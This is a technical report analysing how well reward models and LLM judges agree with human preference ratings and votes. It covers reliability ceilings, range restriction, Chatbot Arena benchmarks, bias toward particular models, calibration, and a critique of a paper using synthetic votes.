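When researchers compare reward scores with average human ratings, the highest possible correlation depends on how many people contributed to each average. An average of a few ratings is a noisy estimate of the population average, so even a model that predicted the population average perfectly would not correlate perfectly with the average of those few ratings.

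Single-rater reliability is the share of the variation in individual ratings that comes from real differences between responses, as opposed to differences between raters. If it is 0.3, the other 0.7 of the variance comes from raters' tastes, strictness and inconsistency. Averaging three raters cuts that part to 0.7 / 3, or 0.23, and leaves the 0.3 as it was. The reliability of the average is then 0.3 / 0.53, or about 0.56. This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which for k raters and single-rater reliability r is

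reliability of the average = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

A model's correlation with the average can be expected to reach at most the square root of this reliability. The table shows the result for a single-rater reliability of 0.3, which is plausible given that weighted kappa was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2. The last column gives the expected correlation between one more human rater and the same average.

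| Raters per response | Reliability of the average | Highest correlation for a model | Expected correlation for another rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| 25 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.52 |

A correlation of 0.60 would therefore be 80% of the maximum with three raters but only 63% of the maximum with 25, the number *Artificial Hivemind* used. In both cases, the model would agree with the raters' average more closely than another person would.

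For choices between two responses shown in random order, single-rater reliability is approximately 2a − 1, where a is the average agreement between people. This is also kappa when chance agreement is 50%. The experts' 71.4% agreement gives 0.428, the same kappa that Lv and colleagues report. The approximation fails when one label is much more common than the other. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to measuring agreement, James (2026) discusses how uneven labels and missing data affect reliability estimates.

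*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (Xu, Zeng and Zhao, 2026) shows that an AI judge can agree more with the majority of a group than with any one member. The judge rated how well generated images matched a description, on a scale from 0 to 2, and four people rated 168 of the same images. The judge's agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was between 0.53 and 0.58 with each person and 0.73 with their majority. Its ratings were identical in both comparisons, but agreement with the majority was higher because taking a majority cancels out some of the individual differences.

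The researchers point out that the judge's agreement with the majority, 0.73, is higher than the agreement between any two of the annotators. That comparison favors the judge, since a person would also agree better with a majority than with another individual. It is fairer to compare correlations with average ratings. The judge's correlation with the average of all four annotators was 0.70, while each annotator's correlation with the average of the other three was between 0.59 and 0.66. The judge's lead is larger than the 0.02 or so it should have gained from having a fourth person in its average. If the human kappa of 0.53 is taken as a rough estimate of single-rater reliability, the highest correlation the judge could have reached was about 0.90, well above its actual 0.70.

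Agreement at this level did not rule out a systematic bias. In a separate test on 40 new prompts, the judge rated images made from a short reference description 0.38 points higher than those made from the image generator's own longer reasoning. Two human annotators put the difference at 0.03. A bias towards one kind of output can matter more than a random error of the same size because the bias doesn't average out over many outputs.

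### Range restriction

A correlation also depends on how much the responses differ in quality. A set that contains excellent and terrible answers is easier to rank than one in which all the answers are decent. If researchers keep only cases with similar human ratings, the correlation falls even though the model's errors stay the same size, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

Suppose the correlation is 0.60 across all responses. The human ratings then account for 0.36 (0.60 squared) of the variance in the model's scores, and everything else accounts for 0.64. Now keep a set of responses whose human ratings have half the standard deviation. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the part that the ratings account for falls to a quarter of its previous size, 0.09. The other 0.64 doesn't change. The new correlation is

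√(0.09 / (0.09 + 0.64)) = 0.35

In general, if the original correlation is r and the spread of human ratings shrinks to a fraction u of its original size, the correlation becomes

u r / √(1 − r² + u² r²)

The formula assumes that the researchers selected responses by their human ratings, that the model's scores rise linearly with those ratings, and that the model's errors are equally large throughout the range. By the same formula, doubling the spread of human ratings would raise the correlation from 0.60 to 0.83. The correlation of 0.70 might be different in an ordinary sample, because Xu and colleagues chose their images so that each of the judge's three scores was equally common.

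Range restriction also lowers the highest possible correlation. With three raters and a single-rater reliability of 0.3, that maximum was 0.75. If the true differences between responses are half as large and the raters are as noisy as before, it falls to 0.49. A study that finds a lower correlation among similar responses therefore needs to show that the drop is larger than range restriction would produce. Readers could check this if the study reported the spread of human ratings in each group or the average size of the model's errors, which doesn't automatically increase when the range narrows.

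### How much of a drop on divided cases is built in

Researchers often sort cases by whether people agree and then test a model on each group. The model will almost inevitably be less accurate on the cases where people disagree, because their disagreement usually means the next person's answer will be hard to predict.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared 13 language models with three human coders, who were the researchers themselves. The models and coders answered yes-or-no questions about 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The researchers set aside each coder's answer in turn and checked how often the models matched it. They called a text clear if the other two coders agreed and ambiguous if they didn't. In the seven studies where the coders were most consistent with one another, the models' agreement was 0.89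 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones. In the other seven, it was 0.81 and 0.65.

When two coders give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them must match the third, so their average agreement with the third is always 50%. On clear texts in the more consistent studies, the third coder agreed with the other two about 92% of the time. Human agreement is therefore about 42 points lower when the first two coders disagree, compared with a 23-point drop for the models.

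The models' own drop has no such fixed size, because a model can match the wider population's majority on every text. If every text divided coders to the same degree, two coders' answers would not help predict the third's, and the ceiling would be the same for clear and ambiguous texts. If every text were either unanimous or evenly split, the ceiling would fall from 93% on clear texts to 50% on ambiguous ones. More realistically, two-thirds of texts might be unanimous and the rest split 75–25. Two coders would then agree on 87.5% of texts, close to the 87% in these studies, and the ceiling would be 94% on clear texts and 75% on ambiguous ones, a drop of 19 points. In that case, the comparison itself would produce most of the models' 23-point drop.

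Nakamura and colleagues also measured how often the models disagreed with one another, which avoids this problem because it doesn't involve predicting a human answer. In the more consistent studies, two randomly chosen models gave different answers on about 8% of the texts where all three coders agreed and about 27% of those where the coders disagreed. This is better evidence that the same texts are difficult for people and models.

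Some of that difficulty came from the instructions. In one study, researchers rewrote the coding rules with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, and agreement among the three coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. So an agreement ceiling depends on the instructions as well as on the texts or responses. Lv and colleagues also trained their experts on practice pairs, required them to match at least 80% of the researchers' labels, and told them which qualities to put first when a choice was difficult. Such rules can raise the ceiling by making annotators more consistent, but the resulting labels may be further from what untrained users would choose.

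## Agreement with pooled user votes

On everyday prompts, the best reward models give the higher score to the response the user chose in about two votes out of three. Most of the evidence comes from Chatbot Arena. Comparing its thousands of individual votes with a reward model's scores shows how often the two agree and which kinds of response the model overrates.

### The 2024 benchmark

Frick and colleagues named their test Preference Proxy Evaluations. They sampled its 16,038 votes so that 20 popular language models appeared about equally often. They favoured models already trained with RLHF because they expected these to be harder for reward models to judge. Just over half of the prompts are in English.

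The 13 conventional reward models in the test matched between 56.6% and 66.6% of votes, with Athene-RM-70B at the top. LLM judges did slightly better, with OpenAI's GPT-4o matching 67.7% and an ensemble of several judges matching 68.6%. The wording of the instructions changed some judges' agreement by a few points. For example, GPT-4o mini matched 66.5% of votes with one benchmark's instructions and 62.8% with another's.

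A baseline that almost always picks the longer response matched 59.8%, which was better than five of the 13 reward models.

| Votes | Ensemble of LLM judges | Athene-RM-70B | Longer-response baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68.6% | 66.6% | 59.8% |
| Hard prompts | 69.5% | 66.4% | 59.7% |
| Easy prompts | 69.6% | 66.9% | 59.2% |
| Instruction following | 69.8% | 66.5% | 57.1% |
| Code | 68.0% | 66.9% | 61.4% |
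| Mathematics | 73.6% | 68.6% | 57.5% |
| Similar responses | 68.2% | 65.8% | 61.3% |
| User preferred the shorter response | 55.3% | 55.8% | 6.1% |

Athene's agreement with users barely changes with the type of prompt. The ensemble's agreement is five points higher on mathematics, perhaps because users there tend to vote for the correct answer and a capable judge can identify it. Response length has a much larger effect. When the user preferred the shorter response, the 13 reward models' agreement with the vote ranged from 39% to 63%.

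Part of that drop is expected even from a good predictor. Users preferred the longer response in roughly 60% of votes, so a good predictor should favour the longer response when it has little else to go on, and it will then do badly on a set made up only of votes for the shorter one. A fairer check is how often each reward model picks the longer response across all votes. If the last row of the table covers all the votes for shorter responses, the published accuracies imply that Athene picked the longer response about 62% of the time, close to the users' rate. Starling-RM-34B picked it about 72% of the time and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward about 49%. So some reward models did overvalue length, but Athene's 56% accuracy on votes for shorter responses is weak evidence that it was one of them.

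### Newer votes and RewardBench 2

Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, tested seven reward models on a different set of Arena votes. They kept English prompts about creative or everyday matters that didn't call for technical accuracy, and dropped comparisons in which the user had called both responses bad. They held out two test sets from the remaining 10,794 comparisons. The table gives each model's average accuracy on the two sets and its score on Malik and colleagues' benchmark, RewardBench 2.

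| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Everyday votes |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 68.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4% | 66.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7% | 66.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 71.8% | 62.1% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT-RM-RB2 | 68.2% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | 64.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 59.0% | 62.3% |

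The scores span 25 points on RewardBench 2 and fewer than 9 on the votes. The two columns have a Pearson correlation of 0.82, but nearly all of that comes from the three Skywork V2 models, which lead on both tests. Among the other four, the model with the lowest RewardBench 2 score did best on the votes, though the differences are small enough to be chance. Reward models have improved on votes as well as on benchmarks. The best V2 model beats its 2024 predecessor by more than six points on the same comparisons, though Arena votes of this kind are public and newer models may have trained on some of them. *DualEval* reported a higher figure, 74%, for a proprietary reward model, but on a smaller test.

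Much of the difference in spread comes from the way RewardBench 2 builds its questions. In five of its six categories (factuality, mathematics, safety, precise instructions, and staying on topic), each prompt has four responses, one of them correct. The reward model has to score the correct response above the other three, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. In the sixth category, Ties, a prompt can have several correct answers. Each Arena vote compares two responses, so random guessing is right 50% of the time, which leaves less room for models to differ.

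The two tests can be put on roughly the same scale by assuming that the three wrong responses are equally bad and that a reward model's errors on the four responses are independent, normally distributed and equally large. A model that picks the correct response out of four 84% of the time would then score it above a single wrong response about 93% of the time. For a model that picks correctly 59% of the time, the figure would be about 79%. The 25-point spread therefore shrinks to about 14 points. This estimate is rough and ignores the Ties category, but it suggests that the four-way format accounts for more than half of the extra spread.

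The rest probably comes from the labels and the responses. RewardBench 2 questions have correct answers, so in principle a reward model can score close to 100%. For the everyday prompts, two independent annotators reviewed 50 of the comparisons and found both responses acceptable in over 92% of cases. When both are acceptable, the vote depends on taste or small differences in quality, or is nearly arbitrary.

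Frick and colleagues also tested reward models on pairs of responses written by the same language model, one right and one wrong, to questions from established tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, code and instruction following. Having a correct answer didn't make these pairs easy to judge: the best reward model averaged 69% and the weakest 56%, about the same as on votes. The language model had made the mistakes naturally, and the right and wrong responses could otherwise look very similar. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B came second among the reward models on correctness, with 64%, but matched only 59% of votes, so a reward model that does relatively well on correctness may do less well on votes.

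Jia and colleagues infer from the 68.7% that preferences on subjective prompts follow a roughly 70–30 split. They base this on human labellers agreeing with one another 70% to 80% of the time, which they treat as a cap. The inference doesn't hold, because that level of agreement between people puts the agreement ceiling anywhere from 70% to 89%, and a mediocre model could score 68.7% even if all users had the same preferences.

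They also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on the votes. Its agreement with users rose only from 59.5% to 64.6% on one test set and fell from 65.1% to 62.3% on the other. They took this as a sign that the votes contain no superficial pattern to learn. But the best Skywork model matched 68% and 69% of the same votes, so users share some preferences that the small model did not learn.

### From single responses to whole language models

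Frick and colleagues' results show that a reward model that is mediocre at predicting single votes can be very good at ranking the 20 language models.

| Judge | Pairwise accuracy | Spearman correlation over 20 language models |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 |
| Longer-response baseline | 59.8% | 0.34 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 |

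The Skywork model produced the best ranking of the language models, although it had the lowest accuracy of all 13 reward models. The baseline was three points more accurate but ranked the language models badly.

Averaging explains most of this. Suppose users prefer language model X to language model Y in 55% of votes, and a reward model matches 65% of the votes for X and 65% of the votes for Y. It favours X whenever it matches a vote for X or contradicts a vote for Y, so X's share of its verdicts is

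0.55 × 0.65 + 0.45 × 0.35 = 0.515

Over 10,000 prompts, the standard error of that share is half a point, so X's lead of 1.5 points is three standard errors. The reward model would rank the two in the wrong order about once in 700 attempts. With 500 prompts, it would do so about a quarter of the time. Its errors shrink X's lead from 5 points to 1.5, but they don't favour either side, so the order will be correct with enough prompts.

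Now give the reward model a slight taste for Y's style, so that it matches 62% of the votes for X and 68% of the votes for Y:

0.55 × 0.62 + 0.45 × 0.32 = 0.485

The reward model's overall accuracy is 64.7%, almost the same as before, and only 3 in every 100 verdicts have changed, but it now wrongly ranks Y above X. Using more prompts makes this error more consistent. After 10,000 prompts, the reward model gets the order wrong as reliably as it got it right in the first case.

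The mistakes of the baseline that picks the longer response nearly all favour whichever language model writes more. The Skywork model is wrong more often, but its accuracy falls only from 56.6% to 54.5% when the shorter response won, so its mistakes have little to do with length.

A judge can also agree closely with the Arena ranking while using very little information about the responses. A judge that identified which language model wrote each response, and always picked the model with the better Arena rating, would rank all 20 language models perfectly. If the better model wins 58% of votes on average, that judge's pairwise accuracy would be 58%. It would be useless for choosing between two responses from the same model. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a web summary of the benchmark by Frick, Li and colleagues, suggests using accuracy when the task is to rank individual responses, as in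 training, and Spearman correlation when the task is to rank language models.

### Reward models that overrate particular language models

Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, had five reward models score the responses of 24 language models to the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a standard test for chatbots, and compared each language model's average score with its Arena rating. The correlation was strongly positive for all five reward models. But the scores were biased in favor of some language models, which scored far higher than their Arena ratings would justify. This was especially true of gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small open model tuned on preference pairs.

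Arena ratings convert into an expected share of votes, counting a tie as half a win for each side:

share for X = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of Y − rating of X) / 400))

The SimPO model had a rating of 1216 and GPT-4o mini had 1272, so users should prefer the SimPO model about 42% of the time. Zhu and colleagues report how far each reward model departs from that figure, as a fraction of GPT-4o mini's expected share. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 departs by 0.639, which means it gave the SimPO model an average probability of about 79%. Three other reward models gave it between 71% and 74%, and the fifth was much closer to 42%. Later Arena ratings narrowed the gap between the two language models, but raise the SimPO model's expected share only to 45%.

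A correlation across many language models can be high despite an error like this. The SimPO model ranks ninth of the 24 models on Arena. A ranking that moved it to first place and left the others in order would still have a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the Arena ranking.

The comparison is imperfect because the reward scores come from AlpacaEval prompts and the ratings come from prompts that Arena visitors wrote. People might also like the SimPO model better on AlpacaEval prompts. AlpacaEval's own LLM judge gives it a 72% win rate, the highest of the 24, compared with 51% for GPT-4o mini. That could mean that its answers to these prompts are good, or that automated judges favor qualities that people don't. Human votes on the same responses would show which, but a 37-point gap is a lot for a change of prompts to explain.

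The bias also seems to extend beyond one model. When the researchers scored all 228 language models with AlpacaEval responses, many small models tuned on preference data, mostly with around 7 billion parameters, ranked near the top. They suspect that shared training methods or datasets are the cause. Generative reward models can show the bias too. On 1,000 prompts, the Arena ratings imply that DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, should beat the SimPO model about 71% of the time. Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B, a judge fine-tuned on preference pairs, chose DeepSeek-V3 only 34% of the time. Two models trained to reason before answering, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1, chose it 76% and 78% of the time.

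To correct the bias, Zhu and colleagues add a constant to every score the SimPO model receives, chosen so that its average predicted probability of beating GPT-4o mini equals the 42% from the ratings. They use the adjusted scores to label the preferred response in each of about 20,000 pairs, then train the reward model on those labels. After training, the Skywork model's predictions for the SimPO model against GPT-4o mini almost matched the ratings, but this is weak evidence because the method aims to produce that match. Stronger evidence is that predictions also moved closer to the ratings for two language models not used in the correction. On RM-Bench, a test that combines subtle errors with varied writing styles, the Skywork model's accuracy on chat prompts rose from 68.7% to 73.9%.

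Fine-tuning the same reward model on actual votes, from a public set of about 55,000 Arena comparisons, worked less well. Its probability for the SimPO model only fell from about 79% to 69%, and its average on RM-Bench dropped from 69.9% to 60.4%. The researchers point out that such datasets contain too few comparisons involving the overrated models. A rating pools evidence from a language model's comparisons with many opponents, so it gives a steadier estimate of how often users prefer that model. However, neither a rating nor a single constant for every response can show on which prompts users prefer it. The mismatch ranged from 0.32 on mathematics and reasoning to 0.89 on factual questions, and using a separate constant for each type of prompt raised the RM-Bench average by a further 0.9 points.

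Style may explain some of the overrating. Before the correction, emojis appeared 2.4 times as often in the responses that the Skywork model preferred as in those it rejected, and afterwards only 0.6 times as often. But lowering every score of a language model that often uses emojis would produce this reversal regardless of how emojis affected the reward model's scores. The two language models write differently, but it is unclear from these figures which differences affected the scores.

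### Confidence

So far, most of these comparisons consider only which response scored higher. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) examined whether reward models' probabilities can be trusted, using the models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard that were trained with the Bradley-Terry formula. They left out the Ties category, so every prompt had four responses, one of them correct.

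With more than two responses, the Plackett-Luce model replaces the Bradley-Terry formula. The probability that a response is the best of four is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores. Scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 53%, 20%, 20% and 7%. (The paper's appendix uses the reward scores themselves in the formula, which would not work if any were negative, so the researchers presumably applied the exponential first.) The researchers sorted all the probabilities into ten equal ranges and compared the average probability in each range with the share of responses that were actually correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of predictions in each range.

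Reward models with small calibration errors also tended to be accurate. This link was strongest for the overall leaderboard score, and weaker for mathematics and precise instructions than for safety and staying on topic. Thies and colleagues suggest that in mathematics a small mistake can make a whole answer wrong, so confidence tracks correctness less closely.

Accuracy and calibration should be somewhat linked. If two reward models both assign 90% probability to their top choices, and one is right 85% of the time and the other 60%, the more accurate one is also better calibrated. However, a well-calibrated model can still be inaccurate if it cannot tell responses apart.

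None of these results show whether a reward model's confidence about users' preferences is justified. The labels in RewardBench 2 record which answer is correct, so a reward model does well by being nearly certain whenever it can identify that answer. A model that was equally certain about two acceptable replies, where users split 60–40, would be badly overconfident, and its calibration error on RewardBench 2 would not show this. The confidence measures in Frick and colleagues' benchmark don't test for it either, because they concern the ranking of the 20 language models. One user vote on each pair of replies would be enough for a direct test, like the calibration check that Bai and colleagues ran on crowdworkers' labels.

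## Prompts with one right answer and prompts with several

The claim that reward models agree only weakly with users on ambiguous prompts comes from *Beyond the Binary*, a short paper that Padmakumar and colleagues presented at a workshop of NeurIPS 2024, a machine learning conference. The paper found a real difference between prompts with one correct answer and prompts with several, but the test was small, the reward model was old, and half of the claim in the abstract doesn't match the results.

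### The test and its results

Padmakumar and colleagues used a reward model that OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, had built from the language model DeBERTa-V3. They drew 25 response pairs at random from each of six datasets, 150 in all. OpenAssistant had trained the reward model on four of the datasets but not on the other two, PRISM and UltraFeedback.

Three annotators then judged whether each pair's prompt had a single factually correct answer or several possible ones, and whether the two responses were clearly different or had essentially the same content with small changes of style. They also estimated how many out of ten people would prefer each response. The majority answer decided the first two questions, and the average of the three estimates served as the estimated share of the population that would prefer each response.

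The table gives the correlation between those shares and the reward model's output, and the average error on a scale from 0 to 1. The study doesn't include confidence intervals, so the ones below were calculated for this report from its correlations and pair counts.

| Pairs | Number | Correlation | 95% interval (calculated) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 44 | 0.802 | 0.66 to 0.89 | 0.163 |
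| Several correct answers | 106 | 0.572 | 0.43 to 0.69 | 0.263 |
| One correct answer, new datasets | 10 | 0.694 | 0.11 to 0.92 | 0.202 |
| Several correct answers, new datasets | 34 | 0.251 | −0.10 to 0.54 | 0.281 |
| Clearly different responses | 124 | 0.640 | 0.52 to 0.73 | 0.244 |
| Near-paraphrases | 26 | 0.631 | 0.32 to 0.82 | 0.176 |

The intervals use Fisher's transformation, which turns a correlation r into

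z = ½ log((1 + r) / (1 − r))

With n pairs, z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval for z, and its two ends can then be converted back into correlations. The intervals are approximate because the method assumes roughly bell-shaped data, and forecasts out of ten may not fit that shape.

The correlation falls from 0.802 on prompts with one correct answer to 0.572 on prompts with several. The intervals overlap slightly, but the difference is about 2.5 standard errors, and a gap at least that large would occur about 1.4% of the time if the true correlations were equal. So the drop is probably real for this reward model and this mix of data. "Weak" describes the 0.251 on new datasets better than it describes 0.572, but the 0.251 is so uncertain that the true correlation could be zero or close to the overall one.

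The pair counts also contain a mistake. The study lists 66 several-answer pairs and 40 single-answer pairs from the training datasets, a total of 106, but only 100 pairs came from those datasets. For the new datasets it lists 34 and 10, a total of 44 instead of 50. Swapping the 34 and the 40 fixes every total and reproduces the study's overall average errors, so the 0.251 almost certainly comes from 40 pairs. Its interval then changes only slightly, becoming −0.07 to 0.52.

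### Near-paraphrases

The results don't support the claim about near-paraphrases. The correlation was 0.631 for near-paraphrases and 0.640 for clearly different responses, and the average error was smaller for the near-paraphrases. In their results section, Padmakumar and colleagues themselves describe the reward model as slightly more robust on these pairs.

With 26 pairs, a fairly large drop could have gone unnoticed. Still, there is reason to expect small errors here. Two responses with the same content should get similar scores, and people asked to forecast preferences between them should answer close to 5–5. Revel and colleagues found that a reward model contradicted human labels more often when two responses were very similar. That finding is compatible with small errors here, because a label shows only which response was preferred, even if the choice was nearly a coin toss, while a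 forecast can show that it was close.

### Forecasts in place of votes

Asking three people for their own preferences would give a very rough estimate of a population share. If the true share is 60%, the estimate has a standard error of 28 percentage points and can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. An annotator who forecasts the share draws on what they know about other people, including people with different tastes.

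Election research offers some support for this. *Forecasting Elections*, a study of state-level US presidential races from 1952 to 2008, compared two survey questions put to the same people: whom they would vote for, and who they thought would win. The two questions gave different winners in 77 races, and the forecasts were right in 60 of them. Voters answered the second question as if each had polled twenty friends. If an annotator's forecast were as informative as a poll of twenty people, and the three forecasts were independent, together they would carry as much information as 60 votes, and the standard error would fall to about 6 points.

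That is optimistic, because voters talk to friends and family during a campaign, but annotators haven't discussed the two chatbot responses with many other people. The forecasts in the election study also leaned towards the forecaster's own choice. If three annotators all prefer short answers, averaging their forecasts won't remove that preference. Padmakumar and colleagues say that evidence favours forecasts over direct votes, but they give no figures and didn't check their forecasts against the votes of a larger group.

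Errors in the forecasts probably lower the correlation more on prompts with several right answers, even if the reward model were equally good on both kinds. It is much harder to guess how ten strangers would divide over two poems than to guess that nine people in ten will prefer the right capital city to the wrong one.

Sorting the prompts into groups is also uncertain. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025), 80 people judged whether each of 50 questions called for a subjective or values-based answer, and their agreement was only 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha. Padmakumar and colleagues don't report how often their annotators agreed. They asked a narrower question, whether a single factually correct answer exists, and people may agree on that more often. If some prompts were put in the wrong group, the true difference between the groups is probably larger than the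 measured one.

### Mixed datasets and an old model

The two kinds of prompt came from different mixes of data. By the corrected counts, 38% of several-answer pairs came from the new datasets, where the reward model did worse overall, compared with 23% of single-answer pairs. A rough calculation suggests that this accounts for about 0.07 of the 0.23 difference in correlation. Within the training datasets, the correlation still drops from 0.835 for single-answer prompts to 0.691 for several-answer prompts, and within the new datasets it drops from 0.694 to 0.251. Neither drop is convincing alone, at about 1.6 and 1.5 standard errors, but the combined drop is about 2.1 standard errors.

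This doesn't account for differences among the four training datasets. The correlation was 0.974 on Anthropic's pairs and between 0.468 and 0.677 on the other three. If many of the single-answer prompts came from Anthropic's dataset, the dataset could explain much of the drop. Comparing the two kinds of prompt within each dataset would be fairer, but the study doesn't include that breakdown.

The 0.974 correlation is itself odd. OpenAssistant's documentation page for the model, *Reward model trained from human feedback*, reports that it matched 69% of held-out labels from Anthropic's dataset and 99.9% of those from a synthetic dataset, where OpenAssistant suspects that some surface pattern gives away the better answer. One would therefore expect the nearly perfect correlation on the synthetic dataset, but Padmakumar and colleagues report 0.573 there, so the two rows may have been swapped.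 They also don't say whether the reward model was trained on any of the test pairs from these datasets, which would have made the test easier.

OpenAssistant uploaded the model in February 2023, nearly two years before the study appeared. Padmakumar and colleagues chose it because its training data was public and it was the most downloaded reward model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, when they ran their experiments. Those are good reasons to use it in a case study, but results from one old model can't support a general claim about reward models, especially newer ones.

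### Could range restriction explain the drop?

When a prompt has one correct answer, forecasts are likely to be lopsided, perhaps 9–1 in either direction. When several answers are good, forecasts closer to even, such as 7–3 or 6–4, are more likely. This narrower range of shares would by itself lower the correlation.

Range restriction could explain the entire drop in correlation from 0.802 to 0.572. By the range restriction formula, the correlation would fall that far if the spread of shares on several-answer prompts were about 52% of the spread on single-answer prompts, which is quite plausible. For example, if the single-answer shares were all 10% or 90% and the several-answer shares all 30% or 70%, the several-answer spread would be half as large. Padmakumar and colleagues don't report the spread for either group, so we can't tell how much of the drop range restriction explains. On the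 new datasets, the spread would have to shrink to about 27%, which is less plausible, although the single-answer figure there is based on ten pairs.

The average error rose from 16 to 26 points. If the shares on several-answer prompts were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, a model that answered 50% every time would have an average error of 25 points, and if they clustered near the middle, its error would be smaller. So the reward model may have been less accurate than this constant guess. Its correlation shows that it still usually predicted which response people would prefer, so it was probably overconfident. A prediction of 90% is close when nine people in ten prefer the response, but 20 points too high when seven in ten do.

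A correlation can easily miss this fault. Suppose half of the pairs are split 60–40 and half 90–10, with A and B equally likely to be the favourite, and a model gives the favourite 95% every time. Its scores are the same for divided and lopsided pairs, yet their correlation with the shares is 0.86. The figures of 0.802 and 0.572 therefore depend heavily on how often the reward model favoured the response most people preferred, and much less on whether its scores reflected how divided people were.

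### Synthetic votes as a remedy

Padmakumar and colleagues tried to fix the problem by giving the reward model information during training about which pairs were likely to divide people. Collecting several human votes for every training pair would have been expensive, so they used a language model, Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They gave it the prompt and both responses and had it choose the better one ten times per pair, with some randomness in the output.

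They then turned the ten votes into a margin. If a of the n votes favour response A, the margin is

m = |a − n/2| / (n/2)

A 7–3 result gives |7 − 5| / 5 = 0.4, a unanimous one gives 1 and an even split gives 0. The human label still decides which response should score higher. The margin changes the loss for that label to

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected − m)

where σ is the function in the Bradley-Terry formula that turns a score difference into a probability. The next table shows what happens when the preferred response is currently ahead by 1. The last column is the strength of the push to widen the gap, meaning how fast the loss falls as the gap grows.

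| Synthetic votes | Margin | Loss | Push to widen the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 7–3 | 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 10–0 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Unanimous pairs therefore have more influence on training. Divided pairs, with a margin of 0, get the ordinary loss. The method widens the score gap in clear pairs without narrowing it in divided ones. Training on the share of votes each response received would narrow the gap in divided pairs more directly. For a 7–3 split, the loss would be lowest at a score gap of 0.85.

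Another weakness of the formula is that it uses only the size of the synthetic majority and ignores which response won. If the human label favours B and all ten synthetic votes favour A, the pair is probably contested or mislabelled, but the margin is still 1, so training pushes B above A as strongly as possible.

Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Act-Adaptive Margin*, use the same form of loss for role-playing chatbots but take the margin from the model being trained. The margin grows when the model assigns a higher probability to the preferred response than to the rejected one. It becomes negative when the rejected response is more likely, which weakens the pressure to score the preferred response higher. They report rankings 13% better than with ordinary Bradley-Terry training, but their full method also adds new training data. They don't test whether the score gaps match population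 shares.

### What the synthetic votes measure

The split among Llama's ten answers mostly reflects Llama's uncertainty about which answer was better, rather than differences between people, because its instructions didn't mention different users or tastes. They called for the factually correct answer to questions, and for helpful replies that do no harm in conversations. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) compared repeated samples from a language model with answers from many people. The model's answers were highly consistent, and in some conditions all identical, even at a randomness setting that researchers often assume gives humanlike variety. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) also distinguishes the two kinds of variation, because people disagree as a result of their perceptions and backgrounds, while the randomness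 setting only spreads out one model's probabilities.

The sampling method made unanimity even more likely. Padmakumar and colleagues used nucleus sampling with a limit of 0.9, which keeps the most probable options until their probabilities add up to at least 90% and discards the rest. If Llama gave A a probability of 92%, B was discarded and the result was always 10–0. If Llama gave A and B equal probabilities, chance alone would make the margin average about 0.25 instead of 0, because the formula counts a lead for either option as positive.

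Asking several different models might work better, since Nakamura and colleagues found that models disagree with one another more on texts that divide people. Researchers have nonetheless kept sampling a single model repeatedly. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trained LLM judges to predict preference shares using votes from Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash. One version used ten votes per pair, and another used one vote per pair on ten times as many pairs. Gemini also supplied the votes for 1,000 test prompts, so a good result there shows that a judge can predict Gemini's votes, which may differ from people's.

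### Did the remedy work?

The retrained reward model did somewhat better overall on several-answer prompts and about the same on single-answer ones.

| Pairs | Correlation before | Correlation after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several correct answers | 0.572 | 0.626 | 0.263 | 0.234 |
| One correct answer | 0.802 | 0.799 | 0.163 | 0.158 |
| Several correct answers, new datasets | 0.251 | 0.384 | 0.281 | 0.244 |
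| One correct answer, new datasets | 0.694 | 0.766 | 0.202 | 0.211 |
| Near-paraphrases | 0.631 | 0.652 | 0.176 | 0.160 |

The gains were uneven across datasets. The correlation rose from 0.472 to 0.658 on PRISM and from 0.468 to 0.585 on OpenAI's summaries, but fell by 0.04 on WebGPT, a set of answers to questions, and by 0.03 on the synthetic dataset. On UltraFeedback the correlation rose slightly while the error got worse. Each of these figures comes from only 25 pairs. Even the gain of 0.054 on all prompts with several right answers could be due to chance. If the old and new reward models' outputs had a correlation of 0.9, that gain would be about 1.6 standard errors.

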